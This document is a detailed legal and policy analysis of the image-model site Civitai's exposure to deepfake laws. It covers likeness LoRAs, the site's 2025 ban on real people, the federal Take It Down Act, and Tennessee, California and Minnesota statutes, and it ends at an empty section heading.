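# Civitai's legal exposure under US deepfake laws, the Take It Down Act and Section 230

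## What does Civitai host, and why did it ban the likenesses of real people?

Civitai is an American website where people share image-generating AI models and the pictures they make with them. It opened in November 2022 and two years later had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Users could upload models made to reproduce a particular real person's face until May 2025, when Civitai banned these models and all other depictions of real people. It cited the new federal Take It Down Act and the demands of payment companies.

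The worry is that people use such models to make nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, shared without the consent of the person shown. How far US law holds Civitai responsible depends a good deal on whether the company itself only stored files or also produced images.

A base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, is a general image generator that turns a written description into a picture. Both of these are open models, which anyone can download and run at home, where no company filters the results. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts a base model to one subject or style. Its maker collects pictures of the subject and uses them to train a few small matrices that are added to the base model's layers, while the original model stays unchanged. A LoRA does nothing without a base model, and it contains numbers rather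 than pictures, which matters for laws written about images. When the subject is one identifiable person, the file is a likeness model, and it is easy to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some uploaders had used as few as 20 photographs. It also found a video tutorial that described the whole process as taking 15 minutes on a good home computer.

### Four activities and one example

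Civitai's oldest business is hosting model files. Users upload base models and LoRAs for others to download, and Civitai cannot see what people make with the downloaded files. It also hosts images, both the samples that advertise a model and the pictures users post to its galleries.

Civitai also makes images itself, through an online generator that takes users' prompts. Users pay in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Civitai has some control over what the generator makes. After the news site 404 Media investigated the generator, the company began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, as 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes.

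Lastly, Civitai hosts bounties, which it introduced in late 2023. A user describes what they want and offers a reward in Buzz, and others compete to supply the best entry. Of the 4,847 bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 2,984 asked for a LoRA and 1,475 for images. Many of the early ones sought the likenesses of celebrities and influencers, and at least one sought that of a private person with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*.

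Suppose a user uploads a LoRA of a named actress, with sample pictures of her fully clothed at a film premiere. A second user downloads it, uses it on a home computer to make an explicit picture of the actress, and posts that picture on Civitai. The site now hosts a likeness model and an explicit image from two different users, and it made neither. The site would have a larger part if the second user had run the LoRA in Civitai's generator, or if the first had trained the LoRA to win a bounty.

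Before May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this rule applied to the images displayed on the site and not to the models, so a LoRA could stay up if its sample images weren't mature or suggestive. People also used the models to make explicit images, although nobody has published a count. In a post on Civitai's feedback board titled *Facial Recognition*, a user complained that such images frequently appeared on the site, and that moderators could miss them when the subject was little known in the English-speaking world.

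### How many likeness models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and four in five were LoRAs. Some 2,800 accounts had uploaded them, including one that had uploaded 975. Tips were not much of a motive, since they came to about $1,500 in Buzz for the whole collection. Uploaders also used the tag for people who were far from famous. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and the subject of one had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

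For the second measurement, the researchers took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, leaving out those with few downloads. They labeled each variant by hand from its name and description. Just over 2,000 were likeness models, and 96% of them depicted women. All but about 200 of the likeness models were on Civitai. The 96% figure comes from this smaller, hand-labeled sample from both sites, while the 15 million downloads were of models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People tend to confuse the two sets of figures, as Ghosh and colleagues do.

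The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how realistic or sexual the results are. One download might lead to no images or to thousands. The tags are only a weak hint, because the rules gave uploaders an obvious reason to avoid explicit ones. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were also tagged "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". The count also depends on accurate tagging and misses anything shared privately. It is good evidence that Civitai distributed likeness models on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much NCII people made with them.

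To study demand, Ghosh and colleagues saved the pages of publicly listed bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025 and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to flag requests for a real person's likeness. A human annotator checked every flagged request and removed the mistakes, which left 323, or about 7% of the total. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31. Only 24 were "not safe for work", mostly meaning sexual, under Civitai's own ratings of their example images.

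This is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 does not process very explicit pictures, so for the 2,095 bounties with mature images it received only the title and description. It would have missed any of these requests that identified their subject by photograph alone. A second annotator might also have classified some bounties differently. Ghosh and colleagues did not examine what the winners delivered, so a bounty with clothed examples could still have produced a LoRA that someone used for explicit pictures.

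Many of these pages displayed a notice about reproducing a real person's likeness. The notice limited the request to work-safe images and noncommercial use, and offered the person a way to ask for removal. Among requests for real people, the study found the notice on 86% of the work-safe ones but only 58% of the others. Civitai has not documented what triggers the notice, which could be software or a box that the requester ticks. In either case, Civitai's system had marked most of these bounties as requests for a real person and the requests stayed up, which bears on what Civitai knew.

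### The rule changes of 2024 and 2025

Civitai first tightened its rules significantly in August 2024, when it banned bounties for likenesses of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting these requests. The rules still allowed people to upload likeness models without a bounty.

In an October 2025 retrospective, Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had told it that January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai did not remove all of it. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April the site banned several categories of content, including incest and self-harm, stopped creators from earning money on real-person content, and made that real-person content harder to find.

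The April restrictions did not satisfy the card processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or memberships by card. It explained that some payment companies classed generative AI sites as high risk, especially those that allow mature content. Users asked why Civitai did not undo the restrictions, since they had failed. Civitai replied that it had needed them just to open talks with specialist processors, and that reversing them would end those talks. The old processor left on 22 May, a day early.

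Civitai announced the full ban that same day. Its *Policy Update* (2025) covers any model or image based on a real person, famous or private, whatever its rating. The ban includes fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai cited a tightening legal landscape, naming the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act, which has provisions on deepfakes. It also wrote that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish the work within the week. The company added that it was developing ways to verify consent, which might one day let likeness models return.

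The payment companies look like the more immediate cause of the ban. They explain its deadline, and they explain its breadth better than the new federal Take It Down Act does, since the Act concerns intimate images and Civitai was deleting fully clothed ones. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, also restricted celebrity and pornographic models and attributed this to payment processors. Civitai's October post is almost entirely about processors and does not mention the Act.

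Civitai's explanation calls for caution because the company is describing its own motives, and blaming a payment company is more comfortable than admitting that its product was doing harm. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, also credits pressure from 404 Media's own reporting. The law may have contributed indirectly by making payment companies more nervous about the site. But deleting clothed pictures to restore card payments does not concede that any statute required it, so the ban is a poor guide to what the law requires.

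### What happened after the ban

Civitai removed at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The figure comes from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had scraped the site. The December 2024 count was 34,439, but users were then adding almost 2,400 a month, so growth may account for much of the difference.

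Many of the files survived elsewhere. Civitai had given uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Its users had expected the change and begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, according to the part of 404 Media's story that Slashdot (2025) reprinted, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers had found models on Hugging Face that produce nonconsensual deepfakes. Nobody can recall the copies that people had already saved to their own computers.

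Civitai's cleanup of its own pages was incomplete. Bounties for real people, including some with sexual content, were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. They collected their data before the ban, so they cannot say how many new requests it prevented.

The ban did not bring ordinary card payments back to the main site. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai eventually split work-safe and mature content between separate sites. It opened a work-safe version, Civitai Green, in August 2025 and added card payments and a separate currency there in October. In April 2026 it made civitai.com the work-safe site and moved mature content to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

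The ban on likenesses of real people appears to remain in force. According to the changelog in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), Civitai changed its terms of service twice in the autumn of 2026, and neither change affected the ban. A model can have a different title, description and cover on civitai.com and civitai.red, but both sites share its file, reviews and download count. In October Civitai began refusing uploads of any file already live on another creator's model. This check detects known files, so it would not catch a newly trained LoRA of an actress whom an existing file already depicts.

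All four activities continue, and the company now does more of the work itself. Since September, paying members have been able to load almost any compatible model from the site into the online generator. Users can also train LoRAs on Civitai's servers using its Training Studio tool. In October the company stopped checking the captions on users' training pictures, and it now checks only the trigger word, the term that calls up the LoRA's subject in a prompt. In its October 2025 post, Civitai had described training as work-safe "infrastructure", regardless of what pictures the LoRA might later produce.

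Civitai still offers bounties, and in November 2026 it added a service for hiring a particular creator to make, for example, a LoRA. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz in escrow and releases it to the creator 48 hours after the buyer accepts the delivery. For now it charges no fee for this.

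## What does the Take It Down Act require of Civitai, and does it cover model files?

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, and it requires many websites to remove NCII within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. The criminal part took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and websites had until 19 May 2026 to prepare for the removal duty. The Act clearly covers the explicit picture of the actress in the example above. It is less clear whether the Act covers the LoRA used to make the picture, because it is about publishing images and has no rule about supplying the tools to make them.

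### The crime of publishing intimate images

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has separate offenses for authentic images and for digital forgeries. A digital forgery is an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, and that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from an authentic one. "Intimate" means, roughly, that it shows genitals, a woman's bare nipples or sexual acts. An obvious cartoon of an actress is therefore not a digital forgery, and neither is a realistic picture of her in an evening dress. The lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) wrote in *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* that the Act prohibits harmful deepfakes "whether intimate depictions or not", but the Act's definition of a digital forgery covers only intimate depictions.

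Publishing a digital forgery of an adult is a crime if the publisher acts knowingly and four conditions hold:

- the person did not consent to the publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows "in a public or commercial setting";
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

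For an authentic image, the first condition is instead that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person shown reasonably expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. If that person is under 18, the four conditions don't apply, but a prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The Act leaves child pornography to older federal laws.

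The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a digital forgery, for example to extort money, carries up to 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor. Courts must also order restitution and confiscate the proceeds of the crime and any personal property the offender used to commit it.

The user who posted the explicit picture of the actress very probably committed this crime if the picture looks real. If she had done a nude scene in a film, the user might argue that she had already exposed what the picture shows. That argument seems weak because she never posed for this picture, but a court would have to decide.

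Civitai's own position is better. The offense applies to "any person", which can include a company, but only one that publishes knowingly, and Civitai does not know about every picture its users post. *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concluded that the criminal part appears to target the users who post images and not the platforms. That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, although the text does not exempt platforms. The Act extends an older defense to companies that merely connect people to a network they do not control, but Civitai controls its own site. If its staff looked at the actress's picture, understood what it was and chose to leave it up, a prosecutor could at least argue that Civitai knowingly published it.

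### The duty to remove images

The removal duty applies to covered platforms, which are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and either primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content" or regularly host NCII as part of their business. The Act exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mostly show material chosen by their operators.

Civitai is almost certainly a covered platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, includes image-sharing sites among the examples of covered platforms in its business guidance. The word "primarily" leaves some doubt. In *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, the law firm Reed Smith wondered whether even a large social network could claim that it exists mainly to sell advertising. Civitai could similarly claim to be mainly an image-generation business, but that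 argument would be risky because users supply most of what visitors see there. Reed Smith advises platforms to set up a removal process if there is a reasonable argument that the Act applies to them.

To use the process, the actress or someone she authorizes sends a written request. It must contain:

- a signature;
- enough information for Civitai to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any relevant details; and
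- contact information.

Civitai then has to remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It also has to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The site must display a plain-language explanation of the removal process.

Civitai does not have to search for unreported NCII. Its duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so if someone makes a new picture of the actress with the same LoRA, she would have to find it and send another request.

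The removal duty is broader than the crime in one respect. It covers any nonconsensual "intimate visual depiction", and only the definition of a digital forgery requires an image to look authentic. Read literally, the duty would cover a nude picture of the actress in the style of an oil painting, even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. She also would not have to show harm or bad intent to have it removed.

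A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The Act does not let the actress sue Civitai for ignoring her request. She can only complain to the FTC, which may not act.

### Is a LoRA a "visual depiction"?

The Act takes its definition of an intimate visual depiction from 15 U.S.C. 6851, a 2022 law that lets victims sue people who disclose intimate images of them. That law takes the term "visual depiction" from federal child pornography law, 18 U.S.C. 2256(5), where it includes undeveloped film and electronically stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress added stored data to the definition in 1996 and transmitted data, even if it isn't stored permanently, in 2008.

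A LoRA is stored data that a computer can use to make a picture. Whether that is enough for the Take It Down Act to cover it is a question of interpretation, and the arguments here come from the text of the statute, not from a court ruling.

LoRAs arguably fit the wording of the definition. A LoRA needs a base model and a prompt to produce an image, much as undeveloped film needs chemicals and an ordinary image file needs software to decode it. The definition requires only that the data be "capable" of conversion, so it might not matter whether anyone had yet made an explicit picture with the file. And because the definition begins with "includes", its list of examples may not be complete.

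Film and image files already contain a particular picture, which the processing reveals, but the actress LoRA does not. The LoRA's output depends on the prompt, the base model and the random noise from which the generator starts, so the same file can produce images of her at a premiere or naked. The LoRA fits the rest of the definition even less well. An intimate visual depiction has to depict nudity or a sexual act, but this LoRA learned her face from clothed photographs, and the base model supplies the anatomy. A digital forgery has to look authentic to a reasonable person who views it "as a whole", and a LoRA can't meaningfully be viewed that way.

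Reading the Act to cover LoRAs would also have very odd consequences. If a file only had to be able to produce a picture to qualify, Stable Diffusion would be a visual depiction of nearly everything it can draw. Child pornography law uses the same definition, so people might possess child pornography just by having downloaded a general image generator that could produce it. Courts try to avoid results like this, and under the rule of lenity they resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

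The better reading is therefore that the Act does not cover an ordinary LoRA of a real person. The argument for coverage is stronger if someone trained a LoRA on a few explicit photographs of the actress and it memorized them so well that it reproduced them almost exactly, because the file would then work much like a compressed copy of the photographs. It is also stronger if an uploader supplied a LoRA with the exact prompt, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) needed to recreate one explicit picture. A prosecutor who wanted to test the definition would do better to start with one of these cases.

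If this reading is right, the actress can make Civitai remove the explicit picture and any explicit sample pictures on the LoRA's page, but not the LoRA itself. Federal law also punishes people who help others commit crimes, but a prosecutor would have to prove that Civitai intended to help someone publish NCII. General knowledge that some users misuse LoRAs would not be enough.

### Private images and bounties

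If the second user makes the explicit picture with Civitai's online generator and never posts it, Civitai's servers have still produced the picture and sent it to one person. Congress did not define "publish" in the Act, so it is unclear whether this counts as publishing.

Publishing ordinarily means making something public. The 2022 law supports this meaning. It applies to people who "disclose" an image, and it defines "disclose" as "transfer, publish, distribute, or make accessible". Congress would hardly have needed to list "transfer" if "publish" already covered sending an image to one person. It could have reused this broader wording in the Take It Down Act, but it used "publish".

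But showing an image to one person may count as publishing it. The Act exempts several kinds of private disclosure, such as giving an image to a police officer or using it in a medical diagnosis, and those exemptions would be mostly pointless if showing an image to one person could never be publishing. Defamation law also treats a statement as published once one third party receives it.

A court seems somewhat more likely to adopt the everyday meaning, but this is less certain than the conclusion about LoRAs. Even if the court chose the broader meaning, a prosecutor would still have to show that Civitai acted knowingly, when software had made and delivered the picture without any employee seeing it. The removal duty is similarly limited to images "published on the covered platform", and the actress is unlikely to learn of a picture in someone's private account anyway. Some companies go further,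 such as Recraft, another AI image service, whose *Take It Down Policy* (2026) covers intimate images "created or shared" there. Once a user posts a generated picture to Civitai's public gallery, the ordinary removal duty applies.

Bounties add little to Civitai's exposure under this Act, which has no offense of requesting or paying for NCII. The Act treats explicit images in a bounty's examples or public entries like any other posted image. A LoRA submitted as an entry raises the same problem as a LoRA on a model page. But if Civitai's staff reviewed a bounty that openly sought explicit pictures of a named woman for publication and let it continue, the bounty would be much better evidence of intent than an ordinary model page.

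### How much of Civitai's ban did the Act require?

The Act required very little of Civitai's ban, although Civitai told users when it announced the ban that "we have to comply" to remain widely accessible.

| Material on Civitai | Does the Act require removal on request? | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic explicit picture of the actress, without her consent | Yes | Yes |
| The same picture, posted with her consent | No | Yes |
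| Picture of her fully clothed at a premiere | No | Yes |
| LoRA of her face | Probably not | Yes |
| Fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face | No | Yes |

Civitai's earlier rules already prohibited the explicit picture in the top row, so nearly everything the ban newly prohibited is outside the Act's scope. The Act's removal duty was also still a year from taking effect.

The ban makes compliance easier because a moderator who sees a realistic nude of the actress can delete it without working out whether she consented. But a site that prohibits NCII still has to accept removal requests, explain how to make them and meet the 48-hour deadline.

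### False requests and excessive removal

Free-speech advocates worry that the deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, notes their concern that people could misuse the process for censorship. The Act does give platforms an incentive to delete too much, because a platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a penalty of $53,088 but is protected from liability if it wrongly deletes one in good faith, as long as facts made the image appear unlawful.

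The Act has no penalty for a false request and gives the uploader no right to contest one. US copyright law, which has a similar notice process, provides both. On Civitai, someone could claim that a nude picture of an invented woman depicts them, and a moderator would have two days to judge a resemblance that may be accidental. The Act's text leaves unclear whether a false request is "valid" if it has all the required parts.

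Supporters emphasize what victims gain. When enforcement began, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the public would now "have recourse against digital exploitation and extortion" (FTC, 2026). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the Act, treats the 48-hour duty as one of the Act's important achievements in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. The text also contains some safeguards. A request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and it can only concern intimate images. A platform only has to comply "reasonably", which should leave some room to refuse an obviously false request.

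Victims need images removed quickly because other people can copy them within hours. That justifies a short deadline, but it doesn't justify leaving out a penalty for lying in a removal request. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and still let uploaders contest a removal afterwards. The dispute matters less for Civitai than for a news site or a social network, because Civitai's ban already removes far more lawful material than false requests are likely to.

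### Enforcement so far

Shortly before the deadline of 19 May 2026, the FTC sent reminders to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that some of what the FTC asked for goes beyond the text of the Act, such as giving each request an identifying number. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* also suggested that platforms share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, so that other sites can block the same picture. Sharing hashes works well against copies but does much less about a LoRA, which can produce a new picture with a different hash every time.

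The day after the deadline, the FTC announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. FTC staff apparently think that an image-making service can be a covered platform, which weakens any argument that Civitai's generator falls outside the removal duty. However, the letters express only a staff view, and the FTC wrote in its template that they are not a "formal determination" of a violation. The violation the FTC highlighted was the lack of a removal process. This suggests that the Act does not prohibit supplying the tools themselves, since these companies would have been the obvious ones to accuse of that.

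In September the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). There appears to be no public record so far of the FTC suing or fining a platform under the Act, or of any action against Civitai. NCOSE reports the first seizures of website domains under the Act.

James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026, was the first person convicted under the Act. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had sent one victim's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The sentence far exceeds the Act's maximum for a single offense because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His plea does not settle whether sending an image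 privately counts as publishing it, since he had also posted images on a public website.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Prosecutors did not name the platforms or models, or announce charges against the companies that supplied them.

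## Which state laws and bills in Congress reach the tools for making deepfakes?

Most state laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares an image, much as the federal Take It Down Act does. A few newer laws also apply to anyone who supplies the tools for making one. These laws matter more to Civitai because they could cover the LoRA of the actress as well as the explicit picture.

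Nearly every state has a law of the more common kind. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* (2026) counted 48 states in June 2026. That figure overstates the protection for adults, because it includes states that only address AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* (2026) counted 46 states in January, but only 18 had laws covering images of both adults and children.

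Most states already had laws against sharing real intimate images, and legislatures have been amending them to cover deepfakes. Virginia did so first, in 2019, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Some states made sharing a sexual deepfake a crime, while others only let victims sue. In either case, the obvious defendant is the user who posted the explicit picture of the actress, not Civitai.

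Three states have laws on tools for making deepfakes that could matter a good deal to Civitai. Tennessee has the ELVIS Act, *House Bill No. 2091* (2024). California amended section 1708.86 of its Civil Code through *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025). Minnesota banned "nudification" technology through *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

| | Tennessee | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the supplier have known? | That the person had not authorized the use of her likeness | That it was helping someone publish a nonconsensual explicit image, though recklessness is enough | The text sets no requirement |
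| Who can sue? | The person depicted, or a recording artist's label | The person depicted, or a state or local prosecutor | The person depicted, or the attorney general |
| What can a victim recover? | Her losses and the supplier's profits | The supplier's profits, plus either her losses or $1,500 to $50,000 per work (up to $250,000 for malice), and punitive damages | Up to three times her losses, and punitive damages |
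| What can the state recover? | No civil penalty under the Act | $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 for malice | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use |
| When did it take effect? | July 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026, but an appeals court has paused it |

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) expanded the state's right of publicity, the right to control certain uses, mainly commercial, of one's name, image or voice. It lets people sue anyone who distributes "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness.

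That describes a likeness model well. The LoRA of the actress exists to reproduce her face, so she would not have to argue that a file of numbers is a "visual depiction", as she would under the Take It Down Act. She also would not have to show that anyone had made an explicit picture with it or that there was a commercial use. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a legal reference site, calls the removal of the commercial-use requirement a significant expansion of the older Tennessee law.

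She would have difficulty proving what Civitai knew. The company could argue that it didn't know whether a given uploader had permission. This is hard to believe for models of celebrities, since a single account had uploaded hundreds of them. Many of Civitai's bounty pages also included a way for the person depicted to request removal, which suggests the company expected that some of these people had not consented. But general suspicion is weaker evidence than knowledge about a particular model. If the actress had written to Civitai to say that she had never authorized the LoRA, and Civitai had kept it up, the company would have little basis for claiming it didn't know.

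The tool provision doesn't cover a general adult model or Civitai's online generator, because neither exists to depict a particular person. However, if Civitai let users load the actress LoRA into the generator, it would be making the LoRA available there too.

Another provision covers anyone who knowingly makes a person's likeness available to the public without authorization. It isn't limited to intimate images, so it could apply even to the sample pictures of the actress at a premiere. The Act makes exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses, to the extent the First Amendment protects them. It is unclear how these exceptions apply to a LoRA, since the same file can produce both a parody and a fake nude.

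The Act took effect on 1 July 2024, and Civitai distributed likeness models for almost eleven months after that, until it banned them on 22 May 2025. The ban does not undo the earlier distribution, but a court would first have to decide that Tennessee law applied, which would be easier if the actress lived there. Unauthorized use of a likeness is also a misdemeanor in Tennessee, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). There appears to be no published court decision applying the tool provision to a model-sharing site.

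### California's law on deepfake pornography

A 2019 California law lets victims sue over sexual deepfakes. A 2025 amendment added a claim against anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" their publication.

It also created rules for a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a service whose primary purpose is to create realistic explicit images of real people. The law treats the operator of such a service as having made and published the images. It also presumes that the operator knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator can produce that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to make nonconsensual images is no defense.

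Civitai almost certainly does not meet this definition. Its users make many kinds of pictures, and even on civitai.red, its site for mature content, explicit pictures of invented people do not count. The actress would have to rely on the facilitation claim.

To win, she would have to show that the second user broke the law by publishing the explicit picture, and that Civitai knowingly or recklessly helped by supplying the LoRA. She could cite press coverage of deepfakes on the site and Civitai's filter blocking sexual prompts about celebrities, since both suggest that the company understood the risk. Civitai could reply that the LoRA had lawful uses and that it cannot see what people do with downloads. Her case would be much stronger if she had already sent Civitai examples of explicit pictures made with the LoRA. The supplier of a general adult model would be harder to sue, because the model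 has no particular connection to her.

California's law defines disclosure as making material available to the public. If a user makes an explicit picture of the actress with Civitai's generator and keeps it private, the facilitation claim fails because there is no disclosure to facilitate. Civitai is most involved if the user posts the picture on its site, because it has then supplied the LoRA, run the software and hosted the result.

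The amendment also puts pressure on companies that deepfake pornography services depend on, such as web hosts and payment processors. If a victim or prosecutor sends such a company sufficient evidence that it is supporting one of these services, the company has 30 days to stop. If it continues after that, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. Texas's S.B. 441 (2025) also makes payment processors potentially liable, but it defines a nudification application as one "primarily designed and marketed" for making fake intimate images. These rules shouldn't affect a processor that works with Civitai unless a court would class Civitai as such a service, though a cautious processor might still avoid Civitai because of that risk.

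In August 2024, before the amendment, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular websites that undress people in photographs. He relied mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public attorneys sue businesses over practices that violate other laws. One operator later agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a court order barring it from running such sites, and several other sites went offline or blocked Californian visitors. A victim suing alone would have struggled to get these results, because many operators hide their identities and some are abroad.

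The amendment gives city attorneys, district attorneys and the state attorney general a more direct claim, without having to prove that anyone suffered actual harm. But Chiu chose sites that openly advertised undressing people, and Civitai would be a harder target. No state or city appears to have sued Civitai over deepfakes.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota's law is the broadest of the three because it doesn't depend on the main purpose of a service. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" images with it, or from nudifying images for them. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that wasn't visible in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person pictured.

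Civitai's generator could easily fall under this. For example, a user could train a LoRA of a classmate on Civitai's servers and give it a meaningless trigger word. Civitai checks only the trigger word, so it might not notice that the LoRA depicts a real person. If the user then generates a realistic nude, Civitai may have broken the law even if no employee knew about the picture and nobody posted it. The maximum penalty applies to each use, so 100 such pictures could in theory cost the company $50 million.

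The case for applying the law to downloaded models is weaker. A LoRA might count as software that Civitai lets users download to nudify images, and so might a general adult model, since the law does not require a tool to target a particular person. But the law exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial, individualized skill and judgment in controlling the output. Running a model at home takes some expertise, although much of that goes into installing the software, and writing a prompt may take very little. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) that the law targets tools that "automate the creation of images and videos". That description seems to fit an undressing app better than a LoRA that someone has to install and combine with a base model.

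It is also unclear whether the definition of nudifying covers the picture of the actress. The picture started from random noise, so the only "original" images to compare it with are the photographs used to train the LoRA. The word "generated" suggests that legislators meant to include such pictures, but Civitai could argue that they meant only edited photographs.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, sued to block Minnesota's nudification law on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect. xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from distributing AI-generated nudes of others without consent, but says the law "extends far beyond that goal", Fortune (2026) reported. It complains that companies are liable even if the person depicted agreed to the image, or if the image has artistic or medical value, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s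 xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026). It also objects that the law has no safe harbor for companies that prohibit nudification.

The state replies that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own, because its users are the ones expressing themselves. It describes the law as regulating what a product can do, not what people can say. It also points out that the First Amendment does not protect some of the images covered, such as child sexual abuse material, and that the law leaves out parody because it applies only to realistic images.

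xAI is right that the law contains no exception for consent. An adult performer who wants to generate a nude picture of herself harms nobody, yet a service that lets her do it could owe a penalty. But xAI is asking the courts to strike down the law in general, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. Cases like the performer's are probably rare next to the nonconsensual ones, and legislators could fix the problem by adding a short exception.

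No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 4 September because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

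Civitai would be unwise to rely on this pause. xAI asked the district court to bar enforcement against xAI itself, so the order may not protect other companies, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an injunction against an official does not ordinarily stop private victims from suing. The law allows them to sue if the victim or the company resides in Minnesota.

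### The NO FAKES Act and the DEFIANCE Act

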